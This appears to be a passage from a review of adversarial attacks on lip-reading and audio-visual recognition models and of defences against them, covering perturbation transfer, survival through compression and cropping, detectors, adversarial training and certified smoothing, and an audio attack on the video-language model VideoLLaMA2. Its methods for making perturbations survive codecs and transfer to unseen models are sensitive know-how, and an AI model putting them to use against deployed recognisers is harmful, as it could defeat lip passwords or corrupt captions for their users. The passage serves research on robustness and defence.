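F is the output of one layer of the image classifier, sim is the cosine similarity and η_k is random noise. The first sum pushes the layer's output for the altered picture away from its output for the original. The second makes neighbouring perturbation frames change the output for the same picture in different directions. Consecutive video frames normally produce almost identical outputs, but the attack makes their outputs differ like those of unrelated pictures.

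The photographs have no order, so no perturbation frame belongs to a particular moment. When Kim and colleagues shifted the pattern by one to eight frames, the success rate stayed about the same.

The attack made six unseen video models mislabel 52.0% of UCF101 clips and 79.3% of Kinetics-400 clips on average, with changes of up to 16 grey levels. Without the attack, the models mislabel 9.6% and 28.6%, so it added about 42 and 51 percentage points. An earlier image-based method, adapted to make a single perturbation for all videos, reached 30.5% and 65.9%. That method lacks both the random noise and the second sum, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time. But in a separate test with equal computing effort, adding the neighbour term helped more than adding more noise samples.

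Perturbations computed directly on a video model transferred badly. One made for a version of SlowFast fooled that model on 98.9% of UCF101 clips but fooled another model, TPN-101, on only 8.6%. TPN-101 mislabels 6.4% of unaltered clips, so the perturbation had almost no effect on it. A white-box result near 100%, like those on LRW, therefore does not indicate how well an attack will work on a model other than the one it was computed on.

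### The 2025 attacks on sound and picture together

*Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* tests how well attacks transfer between eight models that recognise events from sound and video in the Kinetics-Sounds dataset. Each model uses one of two image networks, one of two sound networks and one of two ways of joining them. FGSM fooled the model it was computed on 78.3% of the time and the other seven 31.7% of the time on average. An iterative version fooled the other seven slightly less often, at 30.2%. More steps fit the perturbation more closely to one model, so BIM's advantage over FGSM on LRW could disappear against an unknown lip reader.

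The temporal-invariance attack treats time in the opposite way to Kim and colleagues' method. It averages the features at each time step and adds a penalty on how much that average varies over the clip:

$$L_R=\mathrm{Var}_t\big[\overline{f_a}(t)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_t\big[\overline{f_v}(t)\big]$$

f_a and f_v are the sound and picture features. Keeping the variance low steers the perturbation towards whatever stays constant in the clip, such as a guitar that is visible throughout. The paper's introduction describes the attack as creating inconsistencies between frames, which doesn't match the formula. In a video of someone talking, the constant features are mostly the speaker's appearance and the lighting, neither of which identifies the word. Kim and colleagues' method suits lip reading better, because a lip reader's first layer compares neighbouring frames to detect movement.

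The modality-misalignment attack lowers the cosine similarity between the sound features and the picture features. It is based on the observation that methods that transferred better in the initial tests also left the two less similar. Combining both attacks gave an average success rate of 95.2% over eight models, including the one used to compute the perturbation. Even if the combined attack fooled that model every time, it would still average about 94.5% on the other seven. A perturbation computed on seven models together fooled the eighth every time.

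These rates are high, but all eight models were trained on the same dataset, and most of the unseen ones share at least one component with the model under attack. Lip-reading models may overlap in similar ways, since many are trained on LRS2 or LRS3 and several reuse a published visual encoder. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) shows how an attacker can exploit such reuse. Its perturbations are computed on an openly available video model and also fool systems that others have built from that model for different tasks. The attacker doesn't need to know the task or its training data. An attacker could try the same with AV-HuBERT. However, *SoundBreak* found that perturbations of sound transferred poorly between models with different designs.

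### What compression removes

Nearly all video passes through a codec, which shrinks it for storage or transmission. Codecs such as H.264 divide the frames into groups and store the first frame of each group much like a still photograph. They predict the other frames by moving pieces of frames they have already processed, and store only the difference between the prediction and the real frame. Some predictions use both an earlier and a later frame.

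Fine detail disappears when the encoder rounds numbers. The encoder converts each small block of pixels into coefficients, which measure how much of each pattern the block contains, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result. With a step of 20, any coefficient between −10 and 10 becomes zero. If an attacker randomly moves every pixel in a plain grey 8 by 8 block up or down by 4 levels, the coefficients have a typical size of 4 and only about 1% exceed 10, so the encoder removes nearly all the noise. If the attacker instead brightens the left half of the block by 4 levels and darkens the right half by 4, one coefficient reaches 29 and rounds to 20, so about two-thirds of that pattern survives.

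Prediction between frames also affects whether the noise survives compression. Noise that stays still takes few bits to keep because the encoder copies it from the previous frame, while noise that changes at every frame has to be stored in each frame difference, where rounding can remove it. Kim and colleagues' perturbation changes at every frame, which helps it fool unknown models but may make it fragile under compression.

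The codec can also change which frames an attack affects. If an attacker alters only the first frame of a group, the encoder may copy part of the change into the frames it predicts from that one. The sparse perturbation would then reach the lip-reading model in several frames. A researcher who compared only the files from before compression would mistake this for the perturbation spreading inside the network.

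### An attack that allows for the codec

To make perturbations survive compression, attackers can include compression in the attack and follow the gradient back through it, but this requires a differentiable approximation of the codec. Real codecs round values, and a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is usually zero. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) explains that a real codec such as H.264 isn't differentiable, so training has to use a substitute. For still images, *Human Aligned Compression* describes a smooth approximation of JPEG that lets attackers compute perturbations that persist after compression.

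*RoVISQ* (Chang, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2023) computed video perturbations through the codec and the classifier together, which was possible because the codecs were neural networks and so had gradients. To make a universal perturbation, it averaged the loss over three ways of grouping frames, four levels of compression and random shifts in time. Perturbations were limited to 10 grey levels.

They tested it on hand gestures against classifiers the attacker hadn't used. These are the fooling rates for I3D, compared with U3D and GEO-TRAP, another earlier black-box attack:

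| Compression | GEO-TRAP | U3D | RoVISQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 8.3% | 6.5% | 70.4% |
| Strong | 24.1% | 16.7% | 76.9% |
| Light | 41.7% | 39.8% | 81.5% |
| Lightest | 42.6% | 48.1% | 83.3% |

At the strongest setting, compression nearly eliminated the two earlier attacks, while RoVISQ still worked on most clips.

Xie and colleagues had a much better result for U3D. They set up three computers as a camera, a server and an attacker who intercepted the unencrypted stream between the other two. The attacker decoded the video, added the noise and compressed it again with a standard H.264 encoder at about 350 kilobits per second. The attack succeeded in 44 of 50 runs on activity recognition and 49 of 50 on detecting unusual events. Each set of 50 runs used only five videos, with ten perturbations apiece, so the effective sample is much smaller than 50. The two teams also used different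 codecs and videos. Smooth texture should survive rounding fairly well, which supports Xie and colleagues' result, but confirming it would require running U3D on the same clips with both codecs.

In still images of faces, the amount of perturbation that compression removes depends on the codec. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026), classical codecs removed more of the perturbation as the file size shrank, and JPEG 2000 removed the most in almost every case. The learned codecs removed about the same amount at every size, and one of them removed the least overall. Chang and colleagues ran their classifier tests on a learned codec, which attacks may survive more easily than H.264. They also tested their universal perturbations with H.264 and H.265, but measured only picture quality and file size. The files grew by 35% to 78%, which could alert someone monitoring the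 stream.

Compression can also help an attacker. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) altered images in their compressed form instead of altering the pixels before compression. This was considerably more effective with the same nominal budget. They attribute the difference to information lost in compression, which narrows the classifier's margins between labels. If the same is true of video, heavy compression could make "pat" and "bat" even easier to confuse.

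### From the original video to the mouth crop

A change to the original video must also remain effective after the lip reader's face detection, alignment, resizing and, often, conversion to greyscale.

Software usually converts colour to grey by adding 29.9% of the red value, 58.7% of the green and 11.4% of the blue. A 4-level change to blue alone becomes a change of less than half a level in grey, which disappears if the software rounds to whole numbers. Random changes of 4 levels to all three colours partly cancel and leave about 2.7 levels. If the software then halves the frame's width and height by averaging each square of four pixels, about 1.3 levels remain.

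An attacker who knows these steps can avoid the loss completely by backpropagating through them. The gradient then has the same sign for all three colours of all four pixels in a square, so FGSM moves all twelve values in the same direction and the full change of 4 levels reaches the model. *Protecting Your Video Content* (2025) reports a related result for models that describe videos. When the attack included the resizing, its perturbations remained effective after the video was shrunk from 224 by 224 pixels to 112 by 112. The paper also tests conversion to another file format with the FFV1 codec, but FFV1 is lossless, so this test doesn't show whether the perturbations survive ordinary compression.

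Alignment is harder to allow for. If each pixel of the perturbation is independent of its neighbours, a crop that lands one pixel to the side lines every change up with the wrong pixel. With a pattern of uniform squares 8 pixels wide, seven-eighths of the pixels would still receive the right change. The attacker can also train over many possible crops, much as Li and colleagues trained over shifts in time:

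$$\max_{\delta}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\;J\big(f(C_\theta(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

C_θ stands for cropping, resizing and conversion together, with small random errors θ in the position and size of the crop. The LRW classifier should be easier to attack than LipNet, because its crop stays in one place for the whole clip, while LipNet's crop errors can differ from one frame to the next.

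No lip-reading attack appears to have gone through this full test, in which the attacker alters the original video, saves it with an ordinary codec and lets the unmodified software find the mouth. With existing methods, a researcher could save perturbed versions of the original LRW videos at several bit rates and report the accuracy at each one, alongside the accuracy on clean videos saved the same way.

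### How far the results apply to speech

Mouth crops resemble each other much more than sports videos do. The lips are always in the middle and roughly the same size, so one universal perturbation could line up with nearly every speaker's mouth. This might make lip readers easier to disrupt than action recognisers. But the perturbation would have to interfere with movements that last two or three frames, at moments the attacker can't predict.

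A more important limitation is that these studies all count any wrong label as a successful transfer. Any wrong label would be enough to hide a conversation, but an attacker would need a specific one to defeat a lip password. None of these results shows that an attack with a chosen label transfers to an unknown model. Chen and colleagues' closing-card attack was much less successful with chosen labels, even though they knew the model.

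### Attacks on systems in use

None of these studies attacked a lip-reading or captioning product, so the evidence that such products are vulnerable comes from experiments on other systems. Xie and colleagues ran their streaming test on a small network they built themselves, and Pony and colleagues demonstrated their light-bulb attack in a room.

The nearest example of a commercial target is Google's Cloud Video Intelligence service, which labels the content of videos. Li and colleagues report that an earlier team fooled it by inserting or altering one frame per second, because the service based its labels on only the first frame of each second. A lip-reading system couldn't work that way, since most words would begin and end between the frames it used.

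## Tests of detection and defence

Ma and colleagues attacked audio-visual speech recognisers partly to test a detector. The detector usually ranked altered clips as more suspicious than clean ones, but it did worse against the stronger attack. It also needs a soundtrack. Evidence on how to protect silent lip reading comes almost entirely from other video tasks.

### Checking the lips against the sound

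The detector relies on a synchronisation network, which engineers normally use to find out whether a video's sound runs early or late. The network turns a short piece of lip video into one list of numbers and a short piece of sound into another. Training makes the two lists similar when the pieces belong together. The detector works as follows:

1. Take five consecutive frames of the mouth (0.2 seconds) and compute their lip features.
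2. Compute sound features at every offset up to one second earlier or later.
3. Measure the distance between the lip features and each set of sound features.
4. Subtract the smallest distance from the median distance to get a confidence score.
5. Flag the clip if the score is below a threshold.

If D(k) is the distance at offset k, the confidence score is

$$C=\operatorname{median}_k D(k)-\min_k D(k)$$

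In an ordinary clip, the lips match the sound much better at one offset than at the others, so the score is high. Suppose the smallest distance is 6 and the median is 13, so the score is the difference, 7. If a perturbation raises the smallest distance to 10 without changing the median, the score falls to 3, and a detector with a threshold of 5 flags the clip. A perturbation that raised every distance by the same amount would not change the score.

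Some videos that have not been attacked would also score badly. In a dubbed film, the lips may not match the sound at any offset. A narrator's voice over footage of someone else talking would lower the score, as would a network delay that varies or lasts longer than a second. A steady delay of less than a second has little effect on the score because it only moves the best match to another offset.

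This method is poorly suited to LRW clips because they last only 1.16 seconds. A window in the middle of the clip has about half a second of sound on either side, so the detector can compare fewer offsets than in a three-second GRID clip, unless the software pads the soundtrack.

### Why the stronger attack is harder to detect

Ma and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of altered clips caught against the share of clean clips wrongly flagged. Xie and colleagues define AUC more intuitively as the probability that a detector gives a random altered clip a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

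On LRW, the synchronisation detector had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.99 against FGSM and 0.77 to 0.90 against BIM, depending on the attack budgets. On GRID sentences, its AUC was 0.74 to 0.90.

BIM was harder to detect than FGSM, even though it did far more damage to the recogniser. The detector measures an attack's effect on a separate network, which the attack wasn't designed to fool. At the largest budget, BIM's video perturbation had only about a quarter of the energy of FGSM's, so there was less of it to disturb the second network. BIM also recomputes its direction at every step to suit the recogniser, and a perturbation fitted closely to one network may have little effect on another.

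Results from event recognition weakly support this explanation. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* measured the cosine similarity between sound and picture features after several attacks. It was 47.6% after FGSM and 49.3% after the iterative version, so the iterative attack disturbed the match slightly less. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, lowered the similarity to 35.2% and made the attack transfer better to unknown models. A synchronisation check may therefore catch an attacker who needs transfer more easily than one who knows the recogniser.

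All the AUC figures above come from attacks that make no attempt to evade the detector. In 2021, DARE fooled a recogniser and a detection network at the same time on LRW.

A later paper on detecting these attacks was retracted and should not count as evidence. According to Ramadan's *Retraction Note*, the publisher found problems, including compromised peer review, in a group of articles that contained this one, and the editor no longer has confidence in the results. Ramadan disagrees with the retraction.

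### False alarms when attacks are rare

Another common detection score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged clips that really are altered) with recall (the share of altered clips that the detector flags):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

F1 depends heavily on the share of test clips that are altered. If half are altered, a detector that flags every clip has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.67, even though it does not distinguish altered clips from unaltered ones.

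In real use, attacks would probably be rare. Suppose a captioning service processes 100,000 clips and an attacker has altered 100 of them. The table shows roughly how many of the 100 a detector would catch if it wrongly flagged 1% or 10% of the clean clips. The figures are illustrative. They are based on the assumption that the detector's scores for clean and altered clips follow normal distributions with the same spread, and no study has measured how often anyone attacks such a service.

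| AUC | Caught, with 999 false alarms | Caught, with 9,990 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 10 | 41 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 83 | 98 |

With an AUC of 0.90 and the stricter threshold, the detector would catch 30 of the 100 altered clips, and about 3% of its alarms would be real. With the looser threshold, it would catch 70, but fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. The looser threshold would give an F1 of 0.78 on a test set with equal numbers of clean and altered clips, but only about 0.014 in the captioning service.

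Whether these false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. Checking 10,000 clips by hand to find 70 attacks takes a lot of work, but a lip-password system could just ask the user to try again.

### Comparing neighbouring frames

A detector for silent lip reading can't use the soundtrack, but it could compare frames with each other. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) did this for several other video tasks. Like the inconsistency index in *FeatureFool*, its detector shifts an earlier frame's pixels along the estimated motion to predict the current frame. It then runs the model under attack on both the real and predicted frames. The outputs should roughly agree on ordinary video. A perturbation computed for one frame usually stops working when the pixels shift, so the outputs disagree on altered video.

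For action recognition, the detector compares whole clips. It gathers the model's scores for every activity at every frame and converts them into one probability distribution, P. It does the same with the predicted frames to get P̂, and measures the disagreement as

$$c=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)+\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,P)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

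AdvIT had an AUC of 97% to 100% at detecting attacks that perturbed each frame independently, on models that labelled the regions of a scene, estimated body poses or detected objects. Larger perturbations were somewhat harder to detect. In object detection, raising the perturbation limit from 2 to 32 grey levels lowered the AUC from 98.3% to 83.5% when AdvIT used one earlier frame, and from 99.9% to about 95% when it used five. Perhaps a large perturbation keeps more of its effect after the pixels shift.

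The detector also adds random noise to its motion estimates, which makes the predicted frames harder for an attacker to anticipate. Xiao and colleagues tested an attack that took the detector into account, and the detection rate stayed almost the same. They report detection times of about 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. If these are times per frame, only the shortest are fast enough for video at 25 frames per second.

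AdvIT mostly fails to detect U3D, the smooth moving texture described earlier. When Xie and colleagues tested AdvIT, it had an AUC of 97% to nearly 100% against three earlier attacks on video classifiers, but only 54% to 65% against U3D. At the threshold they used, it caught 10% to 22% of the U3D clips. U3D's texture changes gradually, so a frame predicted from the previous one contains almost the same perturbation as the real frame. U3D wasn't designed to evade AdvIT, but it did so better than the attack Xiao and colleagues built for that purpose, which is a good reason not to rely on a defender's own adaptive test.

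Xie and colleagues then trained a detector on U3D's type of noise. It caught 45% to 57% of altered clips and wrongly flagged 4% to 8% of clean ones. This was an improvement, but the defender had to know the attack.

Other detectors also check for consistency. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) first looks for inconsistency between adjacent frames, then tries to remove the perturbation with filters that work within and across frames. *PAT*, a paper on detecting adversarial video, describes an earlier method that labels each frame separately and flags any frame whose label differs from its neighbours'. This makes sense for an action such as swimming, where every frame should get the same label, but less so for speech, where mouth shapes have to change and a single frame doesn't correspond to a word.

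AdvIT would have a related problem with lips. When a mouth opens, it reveals teeth and tongue that were hidden in the previous frame, and shifting that frame's pixels cannot produce them. The predicted frame would be least accurate during quick consonants, when accurate frames matter most for recognition. A threshold loose enough to accept those frames might miss many attacks. This would be fairly easy to test on LRW, but no one appears to have done so.

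### Changing the input before the model reads it

A defender can process every clip to try to destroy any attack in it, without having to detect the attack first. Common methods include blurring, JPEG compression and rounding brightness to fewer levels. These need no soundtrack, but FATALRead reports a success rate of over 99% against such defences on LRW.

Rounding shows why such a defence can disappoint. Suppose the software rounds brightness down to multiples of 16, and the attacker raises a pixel by 4 levels. Three times out of four, the pixel stays in the same step and the change disappears. The fourth time, it crosses into the next step and the change grows to 16. On average, the pixel still changes by

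$$\tfrac34\times 0+\tfrac14\times 16=4$$

Because the original values of the thousands of pixels fall at random within the steps, the perturbation changes a linearised loss by about the same total amount as it would without the defence. The defence adds noise to the perturbation without weakening its average effect. It could still help if the loss is strongly curved, or if the attack barely succeeded without it.

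Blurring weakens noise that varies from pixel to pixel. Averaging nine pixels with independent changes of plus or minus 4 levels leaves a typical change of 1.3 levels. But an attacker who knows about the blur can backpropagate through it and choose changes that reinforce each other, as with resizing. Blurring also removes detail needed for lip reading, so a study of this defence should report how much it lowers accuracy on unaltered clips.

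### Cleaning up features

Tian and Xu put their defence inside the model, between the networks that process sound and picture and the layer that combines them. They stored features from clean training clips in a memory bank, M. When a new clip produces features f, the model rebuilds them from a small number of stored ones:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\|f-M\alpha\|_2^2+\lambda\|\alpha\|_1,\qquad f^{*}=M\alpha$$

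The first term keeps the rebuilt features f* close to the originals, and the second keeps most of the weights α at zero. The hope is that a combination of clean features can't reproduce the attacker's distortion. Training also penalised similarity between the sound and picture features, which made each kind of feature cluster more tightly by class.

The table shows the percentage of musical instruments that the model recognised under the FGSM attack. PCL is an earlier defence that trains a model to keep features of the same class close together.

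| Defence | Unaltered | Sound altered | Picture altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.46 | 51.92 | 45.19 | 15.38 |
| PCL | 83.65 | 81.73 | 37.50 | 36.54 |
| Memory bank and dissimilarity | 90.38 | 73.08 | 53.85 | 42.31 |

The test set had only 104 videos, so the gain on unaltered clips is just two videos. The gain with both streams altered is 28 videos, which is harder to put down to chance. (The undefended model scores 45.19% here with the picture altered, but 25.00% in the paper's main attack results. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

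These results are only for FGSM. PGD reduced the undefended model's accuracy to zero, and a defence that helps against FGSM's single large step may fail against PGD's many small ones.

In PCL's row, altering the sound lowered the score by only two percentage points, because the model had learned to rely mostly on the picture. Tian and Xu point out that a defence can look robust simply because it ignores one of the streams. In speech recognition, the risk is instead that the model ignores the video. Such a model would be immune to any change in the video and would lose almost nothing on clean audio, but it would be useless in a noisy room, where the video is supposed to help. A fair test of a defended speech recogniser therefore has to include clean video with noisy sound.

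### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts altered examples into the training data. At each step, the software computes a perturbation that raises the loss, then adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower it again:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}J\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

In practice, the accuracy of the inner maximum depends on the attack used to find it. Xie and colleagues trained two action recognisers this way, once against universal perturbations in general and once against U3D specifically. The last column gives the fooling rates for the two versions of U3D on UCF101.

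| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Fooled by U3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | Ordinary | 86.2% | 83.7%, 84.2% |
| C3D | Universal perturbations | 78.5% | 67.4%, 65.5% |
| C3D | U3D | 77.2% | 42.7%, 45.3% |
| I3D | Ordinary | 88.7% | 82.1%, 82.6% |
| I3D | Universal perturbations | 80.4% | 70.2%, 69.5% |
| I3D | U3D | 78.6% | 50.3%, 47.4% |

Training against the kind of noise the attacker used lowered the fooling rate by about 32 to 41 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy on clean clips by nine or ten points. The attack still worked on nearly half the clips, even though the defender knew what the noise would look like.

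Training a model to ignore small changes could lower clean accuracy more in lip reading than in other tasks. Suppose an attack can change each pixel by up to ε, and a clip of "spend" and a clip of "spent" differ by less than 2ε at every pixel. The attack can then turn either clip into the same clip halfway between them, which no model can label correctly in both cases. Separate recordings will rarely be that close, since lighting and head position differ. But the features that distinguish two similar words may be that small, and the model may learn to ignore them too.

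Training is also slow for video because each step needs perturbations for many frames. The method in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* saves time by cutting a clip into segments, computing one perturbation from a sample of each segment's frames, and applying it to the whole segment. The training also follows a curriculum that goes from easy to hard examples in repeated cycles, by raising the number of attack steps and the share of data and model units that it randomly drops.

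The tests used Kinetics-Sounds and an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Methods based on adversarial training beat the other defences, including Tian and Xu's, by 10.9%, and the curriculum method beat the next best by 2.28% on average. In a separate comparison on one model, dropping a fixed 20% of the data and model units improved the defence rate by 3.8%, and a gradual schedule added up to 1.4% more. These gains are modest, and the paper doesn't report the defended models' accuracy on unaltered clips, so it's impossible to tell how the defences affected it.

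Using the same perturbation for every frame in a segment saves time in adversarial training, but it may suit speech poorly because the model isn't trained on perturbations that differ from frame to frame. A lip-reading model would need that training, since its first layer responds to movement between frames. Shorter segments would help but would slow training.

### Guarantees

Tests against known attacks can't rule out a better one. Certified defences try to do so with a proof. In randomised smoothing, the software makes many copies of a clip, adds different random noise to each and takes the label that the model gives most often. If that label has a probability of at least p under noise with standard deviation σ, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

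$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 84%, R is about 0.25.

Xie and colleagues applied this to C3D with σ = 0.25. Accuracy on clean clips fell from 86.2% to about 68%, and the average certified radius was about 0.24. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for this method, that radius covers a change of about an eighth of a grey level at every pixel in the illustrative 29-frame lip clip, which is less than a video file can store. On the same scale, the guarantee requires noise with a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, which would hide most of the detail in a mouth crop.

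U3D perturbations with an L2 norm of 0.5 reportedly reduced the smoothed model's accuracy to between 16% and 18%. On the same scale, this norm amounts to only about 0.16 levels per pixel for C3D's usual input. It's hard to believe that such a small change did so much damage through such heavy noise, so the perturbation may have been measured on another scale. The small radius is a problem whichever scale was used.

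Certified training methods also exist for models that use several kinds of input, and one of them was the closest competitor in the 2025 curriculum study. No certified or adversarially trained defence appears to have been tested on a lip reader in 2025 or 2026.

### Does a second stream protect the model?

In Tian and Xu's event-recognition tests, a model that combined sound and video did worse when one stream was altered than a separate model that used only the clean stream. Clean sound may therefore not protect a recogniser from altered video, or clean video from altered sound.

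The way a model combines the streams makes some difference, but neither of the two designs tested came close to protecting the model. When FGSM altered both streams, a model that kept the two sets of features side by side got 15.38% right, while one that added them together got 3.85%. Adding the features lets a distortion in one stream directly cancel evidence from the other.

Newer and larger models have the same weakness. *SoundBreak* (2026) altered only the sound given to VideoLLaMA2, a language model that answers questions about video. The attack used one perturbation for many clips and succeeded when a previously correct answer became wrong. On AVQA, a multiple-choice dataset, it succeeded 96% of the time. One objective, which pushed the altered sound's features away from those of the clean sound, reached 89% by itself. Making the right answer less likely worked only 10% of the time.

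On Music-AVQA, which asks about musical performances, the 96% attack reached only about 14%. This probably reflects poor transfer from one dataset to another, rather than the picture protecting the model on some questions, because the feature-based attack reached 89% when the researchers computed the perturbation on Music-AVQA itself.

These attacks all exploit a model that combines its inputs even if they are corrupted. Tian and Xu suggest models that recognise which stream is under attack, and the synchronisation detector could partly do this in speech recognition. When the detector's confidence score is low, the software could ignore the video and transcribe the audio alone. With clean audio, Llama-AVSR's word error rate on LRS3 is nearly the same with or without video, so a false alarm would barely affect accuracy. The detector's many false alarms would therefore matter much less than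 in a system that rejects clips.

Dropping the video wouldn't help if the attacker had also altered the sound, as Ma and colleagues did, because a low score doesn't show which stream is at fault. In a noisy recording, dropping the video on a false alarm would also remove useful evidence. A lip-reading system that uses only video couldn't use this defence because it has no audio to rely on instead.
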